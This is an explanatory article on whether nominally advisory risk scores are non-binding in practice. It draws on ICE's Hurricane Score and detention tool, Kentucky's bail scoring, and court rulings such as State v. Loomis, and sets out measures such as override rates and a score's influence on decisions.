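# Advisory risk scores and human discretion: how to tell whether a non-binding score is non-binding in practice

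## What an advisory risk score is, and what officials say about it

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates how likely a particular event is, such as a defendant missing a court date or an immigrant on release ceasing to report to the authorities. Courts, immigration agencies, police forces and welfare offices use such scores when they decide whom to hold, supervise or investigate. They usually describe the scores as advisory, or non-binding, meaning that the official who makes the final decision may lawfully decide against the score. This formal status does not establish how often officials do so, or whether the scores influence their decisions at all.

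The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave a typical account of an advisory score in October 2024. Eric Hysen, then its chief artificial intelligence officer, was replying to questions from Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, about an algorithm called the "Hurricane Score". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that detains and deports people, runs it. Hysen wrote that the score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and serves "to inform human decision-making". The Associated Press obtained the letter, and Parvini, Burke and Bedayn reported on it in *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (2024). A few months earlier, Mijente had charged in *Automating Deportation* (2024) that the Hurricane Score and a separate ICE detention tool do "make decisions" about release and the terms of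 electronic surveillance. The wording of these statements cannot settle the disagreement about what happens in ICE offices.

### The Hurricane Score

The score applies to people whom ICE has released while their immigration cases are pending, on the condition that they check in. The program, called Alternatives to Detention, had nearly 200,000 people in it in late 2024. ICE monitors them with GPS trackers or with SmartLINK, a phone app that matches faces and records locations.

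DHS describes the process in the *Hurricane Score* entry of its public inventory of AI systems. Officers review each case periodically. During a review, an analyst or officer gives the model facts that ICE already holds, which according to Hysen include how many violations the person has, how long they have been in the program and whether they have a travel document. ICE built the model in-house, using closed cases to find patterns associated with absconding. It returns a number from 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest estimated risk of absconding. The officer may then consider that number when deciding whether to keep, tighten or relax the person's supervision and tracking technology. DHS lists no appeal process, on the grounds that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance rules one out. Paromita Shah, who directs Just Futures Law, told the Associated Press that people with a high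 score are also more likely to stay in detention, though DHS mentions only supervision and technology.

The score was still in use when DHS released its latest annual inventory on January 28, 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, writes that the tool was developed under the Biden administration, but the inventory lists its operational start date as February 1, 2019, which would put it in the first Trump term.

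DHS classes the score as "high-impact". Under the White House budget office's definition, which Nextgov quotes in *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), a system is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. Yet in the same inventory entry, DHS says that officers consider the score "along with many other factors". Both statements can be true, since one of many factors may still be a principal one. The label is weak evidence of how much officers rely on the score, because agencies must treat some categories of use as high-impact unless they document a reason not to. Still, DHS found such a reason for 49 of the 238 systems in the inventory, by Hendrix's count, but not for the Hurricane Score.

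Further down the entry, DHS concedes that a wrong score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person if officers relied on it "as a primary factor". Its stated protection against this is that officers treat the score as one of many factors. The safeguard against the model's mistakes is therefore the officer's independent judgment, which is lost if officers go along with the score in practice.

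### What the assurances claim

Other official statements follow the same pattern. A DHS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the department does not use AI outputs "as the sole basis for any law enforcement action or denial of benefits". DHS writes that the output of a social media search tool is "not solely used for action or decision making". Two months after his letter, Hysen wrote in a public post, *AI at DHS* (2024), that the Hurricane Score does not even "suggest" decisions, and that policy and training direct officers to treat it as one of many inputs. ICE's detention tool does issue recommendations, but he wrote that a supervisor reviews and approves each officer's decision and that ICE staff make the final call on custody. In criminal justice, the assurance is often a legal rule. American states have made risk tools advisory rather than presumptive (to be followed unless there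 is a reason not to) or mandatory, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*.

These statements run together claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim officials make is that an official signs the decision. The form or case file will usually confirm this, but a signature doesn't show how much thought the official gave the decision, if any. A supervisor's second signature adds little if the supervisor sees the same score.

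Another claim is that the official may depart from the score. This is a claim about rules, so a lawyer can check it against the statute, the agency manual and the training material. It can be true even if the official has not departed from a score in five years.

The most important claim is that the official considers the facts independently and would reach the decision based on the record. Hysen's "one of many inputs" is a version of this claim. It is also the hardest to check, because it concerns the official's reasoning. In his post, Hysen reports that tests found no meaningful variation in the score's accuracy by age, gender or nation of origin. Those tests assess the model, and he does not report how often officers' decisions were consistent with the score.

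Saying that a score is not the "sole basis" for a decision is a weaker claim than this last one, though the two can sound alike. An officer could read the whole file every time and follow the score whenever the file is evenly balanced. The score would then decide every close case without ever being the sole basis for a decision.

The US Office of Personnel Management has drawn this distinction for hiring rather than detention. Kupor (2026), the office's director, calls the inquiry "functional, not formal" in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a memorandum to agency heads. This means identifying what actually supplied the justification for the decision. An AI output can be a principal basis "even where a human formally approves the result". If the official's written reasons merely restate the machine's, with no check against the application, Kupor treats the machine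 as the source of the justification. This concession is more telling because the memorandum's purpose is to get agencies to adopt more AI. However, the test depends on the documented record, and an official can accept a score and then write reasons that sound independent.

### From points to a recommendation

There are usually some steps between the score and what reaches the official, so the official often doesn't see the score itself. These steps are easy to see in Kentucky's bail system because its arithmetic is public and simple.

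A judge in a bail hearing decides on pretrial release, meaning whether an arrested person may stay free until trial and on what conditions. One condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must put up to go home. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

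Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*, most tools of this kind combine court and demographic records with a questionnaire given by a court official, and assign each fact a weight. The weights are often the least transparent part. Kentucky's March 2011 version had twelve yes-or-no questions and showed the weight of each. The table applies them to an invented defendant, a woman under arrest for shoplifting, a misdemeanor. She moved to the area eight months ago, has a steady job, and is awaiting trial in another case. She once missed a court date on a misdemeanor charge and has one earlier misdemeanor conviction.

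| Question | Points | Her answer | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 2 if no | No | 2 |
| Verified, sufficient means of support? | 1 if no | Yes | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 if yes | Yes | 7 |
| Active warrant for failure to appear or, if none, an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanor? | 2 if yes | Yes | 2 |
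| Earlier failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanor convictions? | 2 if yes | Yes | 2 |
| Earlier felony convictions? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 if yes | No | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape? | 3 if yes | No | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 if yes | No | 0 |
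| **Total** | **24 at most** | | **13** |

The next step turns the score into a risk band, a range of scores under one label. In Kentucky, 0 to 5 was low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The invented defendant scores 13, so she is a moderate risk, one point below high. If nobody can reach her employer to verify her job, she scores 14 and becomes a high risk. If the other case had ended before her arrest, she would score 6 and still be a moderate risk. Judges saw only the band, so a defendant who scored 13 looked the same to them as one who scored 6, but different from one who scored 14.

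The last step attaches a recommendation, an action that the tool or its rules tie to a score or band. Kentucky had none at first. In June 2011 the state legislature passed a law that recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. The shoplifter now comes before the judge with a recommendation of release without money bail if she scores 13 points, but with no recommendation if she scores 14. The legislature made a policy choice about what should follow from a prediction, without changing the tool's questions or weights. Economists have since used the cut-off between 13 and 14 to show that this choice changed what judges did.

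### Four ways to combine a score and an official

McKay reproduces a scale by Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, that ranks decision systems by how much they rely on an algorithm. At the lowest level, the official gets no information from an algorithm. At the second, the official gets only a prediction, as Kentucky's judges did before June 2011. At the third, the official gets a prediction and a recommendation, as the same judges did afterwards for anyone who scored below 14 points. At the highest level, a rule determines the outcome from the score and nobody has discretion.

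Advisory scores are in the two middle positions. ICE's detention tool makes a recommendation. DHS says the Hurricane Score is only a prediction because it does not "suggest" anything, although an officer can easily tell which decision a 5 on a scale of absconding risk favors.

The scale describes how a system works on paper, but its place on the scale can change in use. Judges who follow the recommendation every time are working under a rule without discretion, whatever the statute says, while the algorithm has no effect on the decisions of judges who never look at it.

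### Overrides, agreement and influence

To find out where a system really sits, one needs some measures, and people often confuse them.

An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases with the same recommendation, calculated separately for lenient and harsh recommendations. Suppose a tool recommends release for 800 people and detention for 200, and judges detain 160 of the 800 and release 10 of the 200. The judges have overridden 20 percent of the lenient recommendations and 5 percent of the harsh ones. A pooled rate of 17 percent would not show that most of the overrides were stricter than the recommendation.

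The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, for whatever reason. Here it is 83 percent. This figure can't show that the tool influenced the judges, because they might have detained the same 350 people without it.

A score's influence is the difference between the decisions officials made with it and the decisions the same officials would have made without it. If the judges would have detained the same 350 people anyway, influence is zero, even though agreement is still 83 percent. If they would have released 100 of those people and decided every other case the same way, the score changed 100 outcomes in 1,000. A case file records only the decision that was made, so measuring influence requires a comparison, such as an experiment or a look at decisions before and after a change in the rules.

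An advisory score is binding in practice when officials almost never decide against it and their decisions change when it changes. Both conditions are necessary. Officials could rarely override a score because their independent judgments match it, and their decisions could change with it because they are giving good evidence its due weight. "Almost never" is imprecise, so anyone who calls a score binding in practice should state the override rate they mean.

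An override also requires a recommendation. Between March and June 2011, Kentucky's algorithm rated 90 percent of cases low or moderate risk, and judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those. The other 68 percent were not overrides, because the state had not yet said what a moderate rating should lead to. The same problem affects the Hurricane Score. If a 4 recommends nothing, an officer cannot depart from it, and the assurance that officers are free to do so means little. An auditor would have to test the score's influence directly, by asking whether people with a 4 end up under tighter supervision than they would have with a 2 on the same facts.

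### Deferring and ignoring

An advisory score can fail in two opposite ways. The first is that officials may defer to it, so that the human decision becomes a formality. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Just Security, a law and policy site, raised this concern about DHS's practice of treating certain systems as harmless to rights because a person reviews the output. It argued that people's tendency to defer to automated results undercuts the protection the reviewer is supposed to give. That argument is an inference from research on people in general. It gives a reason to measure what DHS officers do, but it doesn't show that they defer.

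Officials may also ignore the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, their explanation was that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and to particular risk factors and did not account for context. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score, but Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool. The field studies reviewed in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that court staff and judges had mixed opinions of risk scores, and that some used them in pretrial hearings more than others did.

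If officials ignore a score, the assurance that humans decide is true, but the agency gains very little from collecting the data and building the model. DHS says that the Hurricane Score supports "more consistent and efficient case reviews". The score can do that only if it affects officers' decisions, but if it affects them too much, officers' judgment no longer protects against its errors.

Both failures can also occur in one office. Wildeman's caseworkers passed over the middling scores but paid attention to the very high and very low ones. Officials may also practice selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits their prior view of a person or group and discounting it otherwise. An average over all cases could then look like healthy, moderate use of a tool that officials hardly ever judge on its merits.

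## What courts require of a judge who uses a score

The first thing to establish about a score is its formal status. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a sentencing judge may consider a risk score but may not treat it as the determinative factor, a distinction that is harder to apply than it sounds. Legal scholars were still disputing the case in 2026.

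### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and they charged him with five offenses. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them when sentencing him to up to seventeen and a half years, the maximum for the two admitted offenses.

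The judge received a presentence report on Loomis's background, with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool made by a company then called Northpointe. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: offending before trial, offending in general and violent offending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence.

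Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under earlier supervision), and the risk assessment tools. He imposed a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that using COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because he could not check a score whose workings were a trade secret, because the score described a group rather than him, and because the tool used gender. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know which state's population the tool had compared Loomis with. Horne answered that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and that the sentence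 "would have been exactly the same" without them.

### The limits and the warnings

No justice dissented from the decision to uphold the sentence. On secrecy, Bradley reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers it listed. She held that a score based on group data can help a judge individualize a sentence as long as other factors support the result. She accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

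The Wisconsin court allows judges to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. It prohibits judges from using them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. When a judge assesses whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, the score may be one factor but not the determinative one. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

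Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits in writing, along with five cautions:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
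- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. It also needs regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Its makers intended it for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The caution about race drew partly on a ProPublica investigation published two months earlier. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants, but Northpointe disputed the analysis. The court allowed for updates to the list as research advanced.

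The limits are difficult to reconcile. A judge who concludes that an offender cannot live safely under supervision has usually decided on prison, as Horne did when he ruled out probation. The score may count toward the first conclusion but may not determine the second, although a judge reaches both at the same time. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, raised the practical difficulty in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report reprinted by Urban Milwaukee. He said that, all else equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

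### Telling "considered" from "determinative"

A score is determinative if the decision would have been different without it. An appeal court can't observe that other decision, because the transcript records only what the judge did after seeing the score. The Wisconsin court therefore looked at the other reasons the judge gave and at the judge's statement that those reasons would have been enough.

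Suppose two judges sentence men with identical records. The first would have imposed six years with or without the score. The second was leaning toward four, saw three high risk scores on a chart and settled on six. Both judges cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's failures on supervision, and these reasons are true, lawful and sufficient for six years. An appeal court would uphold both sentences, although the score added two years to the second.

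The test is easier to pass when the range of lawful sentences is wide. The range in Loomis's case ran up to seventeen and a half years, and the facts could have supported many sentences within it. COMPAS also draws largely on criminal history, so most people with a high score have a record that would justify a harsh sentence by itself, and a judge will rarely struggle to find "independent" support. The test constrains judges more when the record and the score diverge. For example, Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offense. A judge who imprisoned that person as a violent risk would have less independent support for the sentence.

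Horne's assurance is also weaker evidence than it looks. He gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and even an honest judge cannot know how he would have decided without a score he has already seen. Bradley accepted the assurance and concluded that Horne had given the score little or no weight, though he had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. She relied on it again to excuse his not having seen the five cautions when he sentenced Loomis.

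The defense had not asked the court to decide whether the score changed the sentence. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. He argued that any use of the score was an error, whatever other reasons supported the sentence.

Two justices who agreed with the result were uneasy about the line the court had drawn. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it, and she complained that the majority used the two words interchangeably. Her dictionary definitions distinguish the two words, but a judge who relies on a score can still write that he considered it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would give an appeal court more to review. She also disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked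 both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, after the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) also points out that the court praised risk assessments for their ability to improve decisions, yet upheld the use of this one on the ground that the decision would have been the same without it. If a score did improve a sentence, the judge could not truthfully say, as Horne did, that the sentence would have been the same without it. The court did not make clear how much change it would tolerate.

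Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not account for. Bradley cited this figure, which could serve as a rough benchmark, and wrote that she expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. She did not require anyone to count how often judges disagree with the score.

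### The case for reviewing reasons

A reasonable argument for the court's approach is that sentencing judges weigh many contestable things, such as a victim's account, a probation officer's opinion and their own impression of the defendant's remorse, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. If the law required proof that no disputed input had changed the outcome, few sentences would survive an appeal. Appeal courts ask for proper reasons instead, and in Wisconsin a judge's failure to explain the reasoning behind a sentence is an error they can correct.

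Both sides can also see a score and challenge it, which they cannot do with a judge's hunch. Bradley quoted an earlier Wisconsin ruling that warned judges against conclusions about human nature that merely feel right at the time. If judges would otherwise rely on intuition alone, excluding the score would not necessarily make sentencing fairer or easier to review.

This is a good argument for letting judges see scores, but a less convincing one that review of their reasons will catch overreliance. A victim's account affects one case, while a scoring tool can repeat the same error in cases across a whole state. A defendant can also ask a probation officer to justify an opinion. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Wisconsin court never addressed the fact that Loomis could not see how much each of his answers counted toward his score. He could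 correct a wrong entry but could not show that a correct entry had too much weight.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show that a score suits a particular defendant. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that the court avoided asking whether an aggregate measure was suitable for Loomis's own case by appealing to accuracy. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), the warnings identify general risks but don't give a defendant the access he needs to find out whether those risks arise in his case.

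Expert witnesses can examine a proprietary risk tool only if a judge orders it, and they have to finish within the timeframe of the trial. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2021 federal case *Flores v. Stanford*, in which the owners of COMPAS also placed strict confidentiality conditions on the expert who examined it.

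Courts outside criminal justice have reasoned similarly. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* discusses *Mehrara*, a Canadian immigration case in which the court ruled that the technology had not fettered the officer's reasoning. The court reached this ruling without granting access to the officers' working notes or the risk indicator score, and an applicant who cannot see the score has no way of arguing that the officer simply followed it.

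### Indiana and Virginia

Indiana's highest court had approved the use of scores six years before Wisconsin's did. Justice Dickson wrote for a unanimous court in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The defendant, a 20-year-old, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The advisory sentence for the offense was eighteen months. The trial judge gave him the maximum of three years, added three more for being a habitual offender, and suspended two of the six.

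Malenchik's presentence report included a score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which is in the high-risk category. Probation officers complete this assessment partly from facts such as criminal history and partly from their own judgments about a person's attitudes, companions and family life. The trial judge mentioned the result twice. The transcript of the second mention lacked punctuation and could be read two ways. The judge may have meant that the risk of reoffending was high according to the LSI-R and a drug screening test, or that according to those tests there were several things for Malenchik to work on.

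Dickson conceded in a footnote that the court did not know which the judge meant. The difference matters under the rule the court then set. It held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and must not determine the overall length of a sentence, but may help a judge decide how the person serves it. The trial judge may have been using the score to justify severity on the first reading, but on the second he was using it to plan treatment, which the court allows. Dickson nevertheless found that the sentence "was clearly based on factors apart from" the test results. He had good reason to think other factors could support it, since Malenchik was already on probation and had a long record. But as in Wisconsin, this shows that the sentence was justified without showing what part the score played.

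The distinction between the length of a sentence and the manner of serving it also gives defendants limited protection, because Indiana judges may use scores when deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence. Malenchik's suspended portion was two years, so a decision about "manner" could determine whether a defendant spends two years in custody.

Indiana's court supported the tools more strongly than Wisconsin's did. It encouraged judges to use them and did not require a warning. It also rejected a lower court's view, in *Rhodes v. State* (2008), that standardized scoring undercuts a judge's duty to craft an individual sentence. The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* reports that the court applied the same reasoning in a companion case to uphold an eight-year sentence for child molesting.

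Virginia's Court of Appeals had required less than either. The state's sentencing guidelines recommend a range, which a risk score can change for sex offenses. Christopher Brooks pleaded guilty to statutory rape. The guidelines first recommended 7 to 16 months in custody, and his risk score raised the upper limit to 24. The judge sentenced him to ten years but suspended all except 18 months, two months above the original limit.

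Brooks argued that the adjustment was fundamentally unfair and denied him due process. Judge Rudolph Bumgardner (2004), in *Christopher Drew Brooks v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, replied that the guidelines were not binding and that the trial judge had discretion. Appellate review ended once the court found that the sentence fell within the statutory range of two to ten years. The trial judge had said that every case "rises and falls on its own". Bumgardner did not ask whether Brooks would have received 18 months if the recommendation had still stopped at 16 months.

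The freedom to depart was therefore enough to defeat the challenge, however heavily the judge had relied on the score. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent, but within three weeks other panels of the same court had affirmed two more convictions in which defendants objected to a risk instrument. *Antonio N. Woodson v Commonwealth* (Clements, 2004) found no error in a trial court's refusal to strike the risk assessment from the guidelines. *Brian David Luttrell v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (Benton, 2004) affirmed despite a claim that the instrument was unreliable. Researchers have since used data on many cases to study whether Virginia judges in general sentence differently because of the scores.

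### Whether the Wisconsin warning works

The written warning is the most distinctive part of the Wisconsin ruling, and it rests on the assumption that a judge who knows a tool's weaknesses will give it less weight. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested this assumption with 878 members of the American public who had jury experience. They worked from fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the likelihood of reoffending, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail.

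The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but they didn't change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who later reoffended. The results were essentially the same when the researchers rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions had low accuracy. The court's warnings also left bail decisions unchanged whether or not participants first made a decision without the machine's prediction. Including more cases of violent crime made no difference.

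Only a much stronger treatment changed decisions. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave participants feedback, paid them for correct answers and added striking graphical warnings, participants became less likely to follow the machine. But they departed from its advice more often when it was closer to the truth, so they had not become better at telling good advice from bad.

The experiment is limited evidence about Wisconsin's courts because its participants were not judges, they decided about bail rather than sentences, and nobody went to jail as a result. A judge who sees the same warning in hundreds of reports might learn from it or stop reading it. Still, the finding that people can revise an estimate without revising the decision raises doubts about the court's approach. A judge could sincerely acknowledge every caution on the list and pass the same sentence as before. An auditor shouldn't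 count a warning as a safeguard until someone has checked whether decisions changed after officials began receiving it.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

A judge's freedom to depart from a score depends partly on how the rule is worded. When the Wisconsin court surveyed other states in 2016, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a defendant's assessment, while Louisiana allowed some courts to use one. A judge who must consider a score can still reject it. A rule that sets a default outcome for each score is more restrictive, even if it allows exceptions.

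Virginia's guidelines statute (*2006 Code of Virginia § 19.2-298.01*) provides for a written explanation when a judge departs from the guidelines, and the clerk must send it to the state sentencing commission within five days. Under a rule of this kind, an 18-month sentence needs an explanation if the recommended limit is 16 months but not if it is 24, so following the recommendation saves the judge work. In Wisconsin, a judge who uses a score has to give other reasons for the sentence. An auditor should find out whether officials who agree with a score also have to explain their decisions.

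A score may be allowed to affect a sentence in only one direction. Wisconsin lets judges use a low score to keep someone out of prison but forbids them to use a high one to decide on prison. In Brooks's case, the score raised the top of the recommended range but not the bottom. A tool that can only make outcomes harsher needs different scrutiny from one that can only make them more lenient, and the rules on departing from a recommendation may also differ by direction.

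In Wisconsin, an appeal court reads the judge's reasons but strongly presumes that the sentence is reasonable, and a defendant who alleges that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. In Virginia, the appeal court checked only that the sentence was within the statutory limits. Any reviewer needs the score and the official's reasons, and would learn far more if the official had also recorded, before seeing the score, what they intended to do.

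## Tracing how a score reaches a decision: the US immigration detention tool

A sentencing judge gives reasons in open court, and an appeal court can read them. Inside an agency, a score usually reaches the official on a screen that the agency designed, and managers can redesign the screen without touching the rule that makes the score advisory. The second step in assessing a score is therefore to follow it through the office, from the facts someone types in to the decision someone signs. Discretion can narrow at several points along the way:

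- The software may be unable to recommend every lawful outcome. If it never recommends release, an official who releases someone must always act without its support.
- One outcome follows if nobody does anything. Officials who are busy or unsure will tend to leave that default in place.
- An official may have to write down reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it.
- A departure may need a supervisor's approval, and supervisors may approve departures in one direction more readily than in the other.
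- The file may leave out the score, or the options the software did not offer, so a later reviewer cannot tell what shaped the decision.

Researchers and lawyers have documented most of these for one tool, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). ICE uses it after an arrest to help decide whether to hold the person while their immigration case proceeds. The RCA is separate from the Hurricane Score, which ICE applies to people it has already released.

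### From arrest to decision

Congress requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain criminal convictions. Under the law, the government "may" detain most others or "may" release them on a bond of at least $1,500 or on conditions. The regulation for this second group requires the arrested person to satisfy the officer that release would not endanger anyone and that they will appear for future proceedings. Otherwise the officer detains them, so detention was the default even before ICE had any software.

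*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) gives the fullest account of how the tool works. It is based on documents that Evans and Koulish obtained through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit, and it took them four years to get the scoring rules. DHS at first said it had no records of the risk algorithm, although it had described the tool to Congress and the press.

An ICE officer enters facts about the person, and the software works through separate modules. One checks whether detention is mandatory, and another checks for a "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness or responsibility for a child. Two more rate the person's risk of flight and risk to public safety as low, medium or high. The software then combines the results into a recommendation. As ICE first configured it, the RCA could recommend detention without bond, detention with a chance of release on bond,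 or release under supervision. It could also make no recommendation and leave the decision to a supervisor.

The officer accepts or overrides the recommendation, and a supervisor then approves or changes the result. Formally, each person gets two human reviews, but both reviewers work for the agency that made the arrest. The UN refugee agency commented that an early version of the tool "may lead only to artificial individual assessments rather than real ones".

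A detained person can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, often after weeks or months. The judge may consider any available information, but Evans and Koulish found that ICE keeps the RCA result from immigration judges, detainees and their lawyers. The secrecy has consequences when the software is wrong. The module on mandatory detention misclassified some people facing removal on domestic violence grounds, whom Congress had left out of the mandatory detention law. ICE told them in its paperwork they had no right to a judge's review, and they had to keep demanding one.

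### Fitting the tool to the supervisors

When ICE introduced the RCA nationwide, it told supervisors to override recommendations that conflicted with their local office's existing policy on detention and bond. Supervisors had a great deal of discretion, but little of it involved judging the individual case. A supervisor who detained a low-risk person because the office always detained such people was overriding the tool to follow another general rule.

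ICE then changed the software to reduce the number of overrides. Evans and Koulish identify new versions of the rules in January 2014 and February 2015. Over these versions, ICE raised the scores for certain offenses and moved the thresholds between risk levels, so that some characteristics it had rated as low danger were now rated as moderate. For some risk combinations, the tool stopped recommending release or bond and referred the case to a supervisor instead. ICE also replaced many of the original flight-risk factors with factors tied to its enforcement priorities, meaning the kinds of immigrants the government most wanted to deport.

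These changes make the RCA's agreement rate hard to interpret. Agreement can rise because officials defer to a tool, but ICE also adjusted this one to recommend what supervisors were already doing. A supervisor who saw a "moderate" rating after the changes could not tell whether the person was more dangerous than people rated "low" the year before or whether ICE had changed the scoring. Evans and Koulish asked for the data justifying the choice of risk factors, their weights and the later changes, but received no document explaining them.

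They conclude that the RCA automates unconstitutional detention, a legal argument that depends on more than the software's history. ICE's own rules and memoranda support the narrower finding that the agency rewrote a risk scale to reduce disagreement with it.

### June 5, 2017

Besides moving thresholds, ICE removed recommendations from the tool. In the New York field office, the tool last recommended bond on February 13, 2015, and last recommended release on June 5, 2017. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a report on the New York office, notes that the first change came under Obama and the second under Trump. After both changes, the tool's only substantive recommendation was detention without bond. In all other cases, it referred the decision to a supervisor.

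ICE confirmed the second change when Reuters reported it in 2018. Its spokesman said that the agency had removed the "release" recommendation but that staff could override the tool, according to Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool to Make Sure It Can Always Keep* (2018). Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* quotes ICE as saying that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility. In New York, the tool made no bond recommendation in any of the 11,185 cases after the February 2015 date, though ICE's statement may have been true of the software's design or of other offices.

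The spokesman's point about overrides is the standard assurance, and the sudden change in the software made it testable. If officers were using the RCA as one input and judging each person on the facts, removing a recommendation should have barely changed how many people they released. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect on releases.

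He used regression discontinuity in time, which involves fitting one trend to the release rate before a change and another to the rate after it, then measuring the gap between the two at the date of the change. A gradual shift, such as a growing share of arrests involving criminal charges, would change the slope of the trends but would not produce a gap. The method works only if nothing else affecting release changed abruptly at the same time.

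Releases, including release on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions shortly before the change to around 5 percent shortly after it. The law had not changed, and the cases in the two periods were similar. If officers had judged each case independently of the score, they would have released about the same share of people in both periods.

Officers overrode slightly more of the detention recommendations after the change, but this is weak evidence of independence. Before June 5, an officer who released a low-risk person was often agreeing with the tool, and afterwards the same decision counted as an override. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases, so officers would have had to override it far more often just to keep releasing the same people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release.

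When the tool could still recommend release, officers rejected that recommendation well over half the time, but they "virtually never" rejected a recommendation to detain. Hausman knew of no other setting in which officials so rarely overrode a detention recommendation. The RCA was therefore close to binding in practice when it recommended detention, but much less so when it recommended release.

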